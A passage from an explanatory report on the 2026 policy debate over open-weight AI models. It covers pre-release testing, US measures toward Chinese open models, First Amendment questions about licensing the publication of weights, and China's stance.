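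Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amodei has the better argument on the main point, because testing before release is the only one of these measures that deals directly with misuse and happens before the weights are released, which can't be undone. The letter is right that attackers and defenders both gain from open weights, but the balance probably differs between software, which people can repair, and biology, where repair is slow.

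According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the United States had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their developers on its trade blacklist. The measures under way were restrictions on government purchases, support for American open models and technical defences against distillation. Anthropic, for example, stopped API users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

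A licence requirement for publishing weights could also conflict with the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and advises lawmakers to include speech protections either way.

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so American rules would not cover them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, therefore wants the United States to develop safer open models of its own. Ordinary users might switch to these, but someone planning an attack could still choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate at least against biological weapons. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in a July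 speech Xi Jinping called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability". Webster thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance the two.
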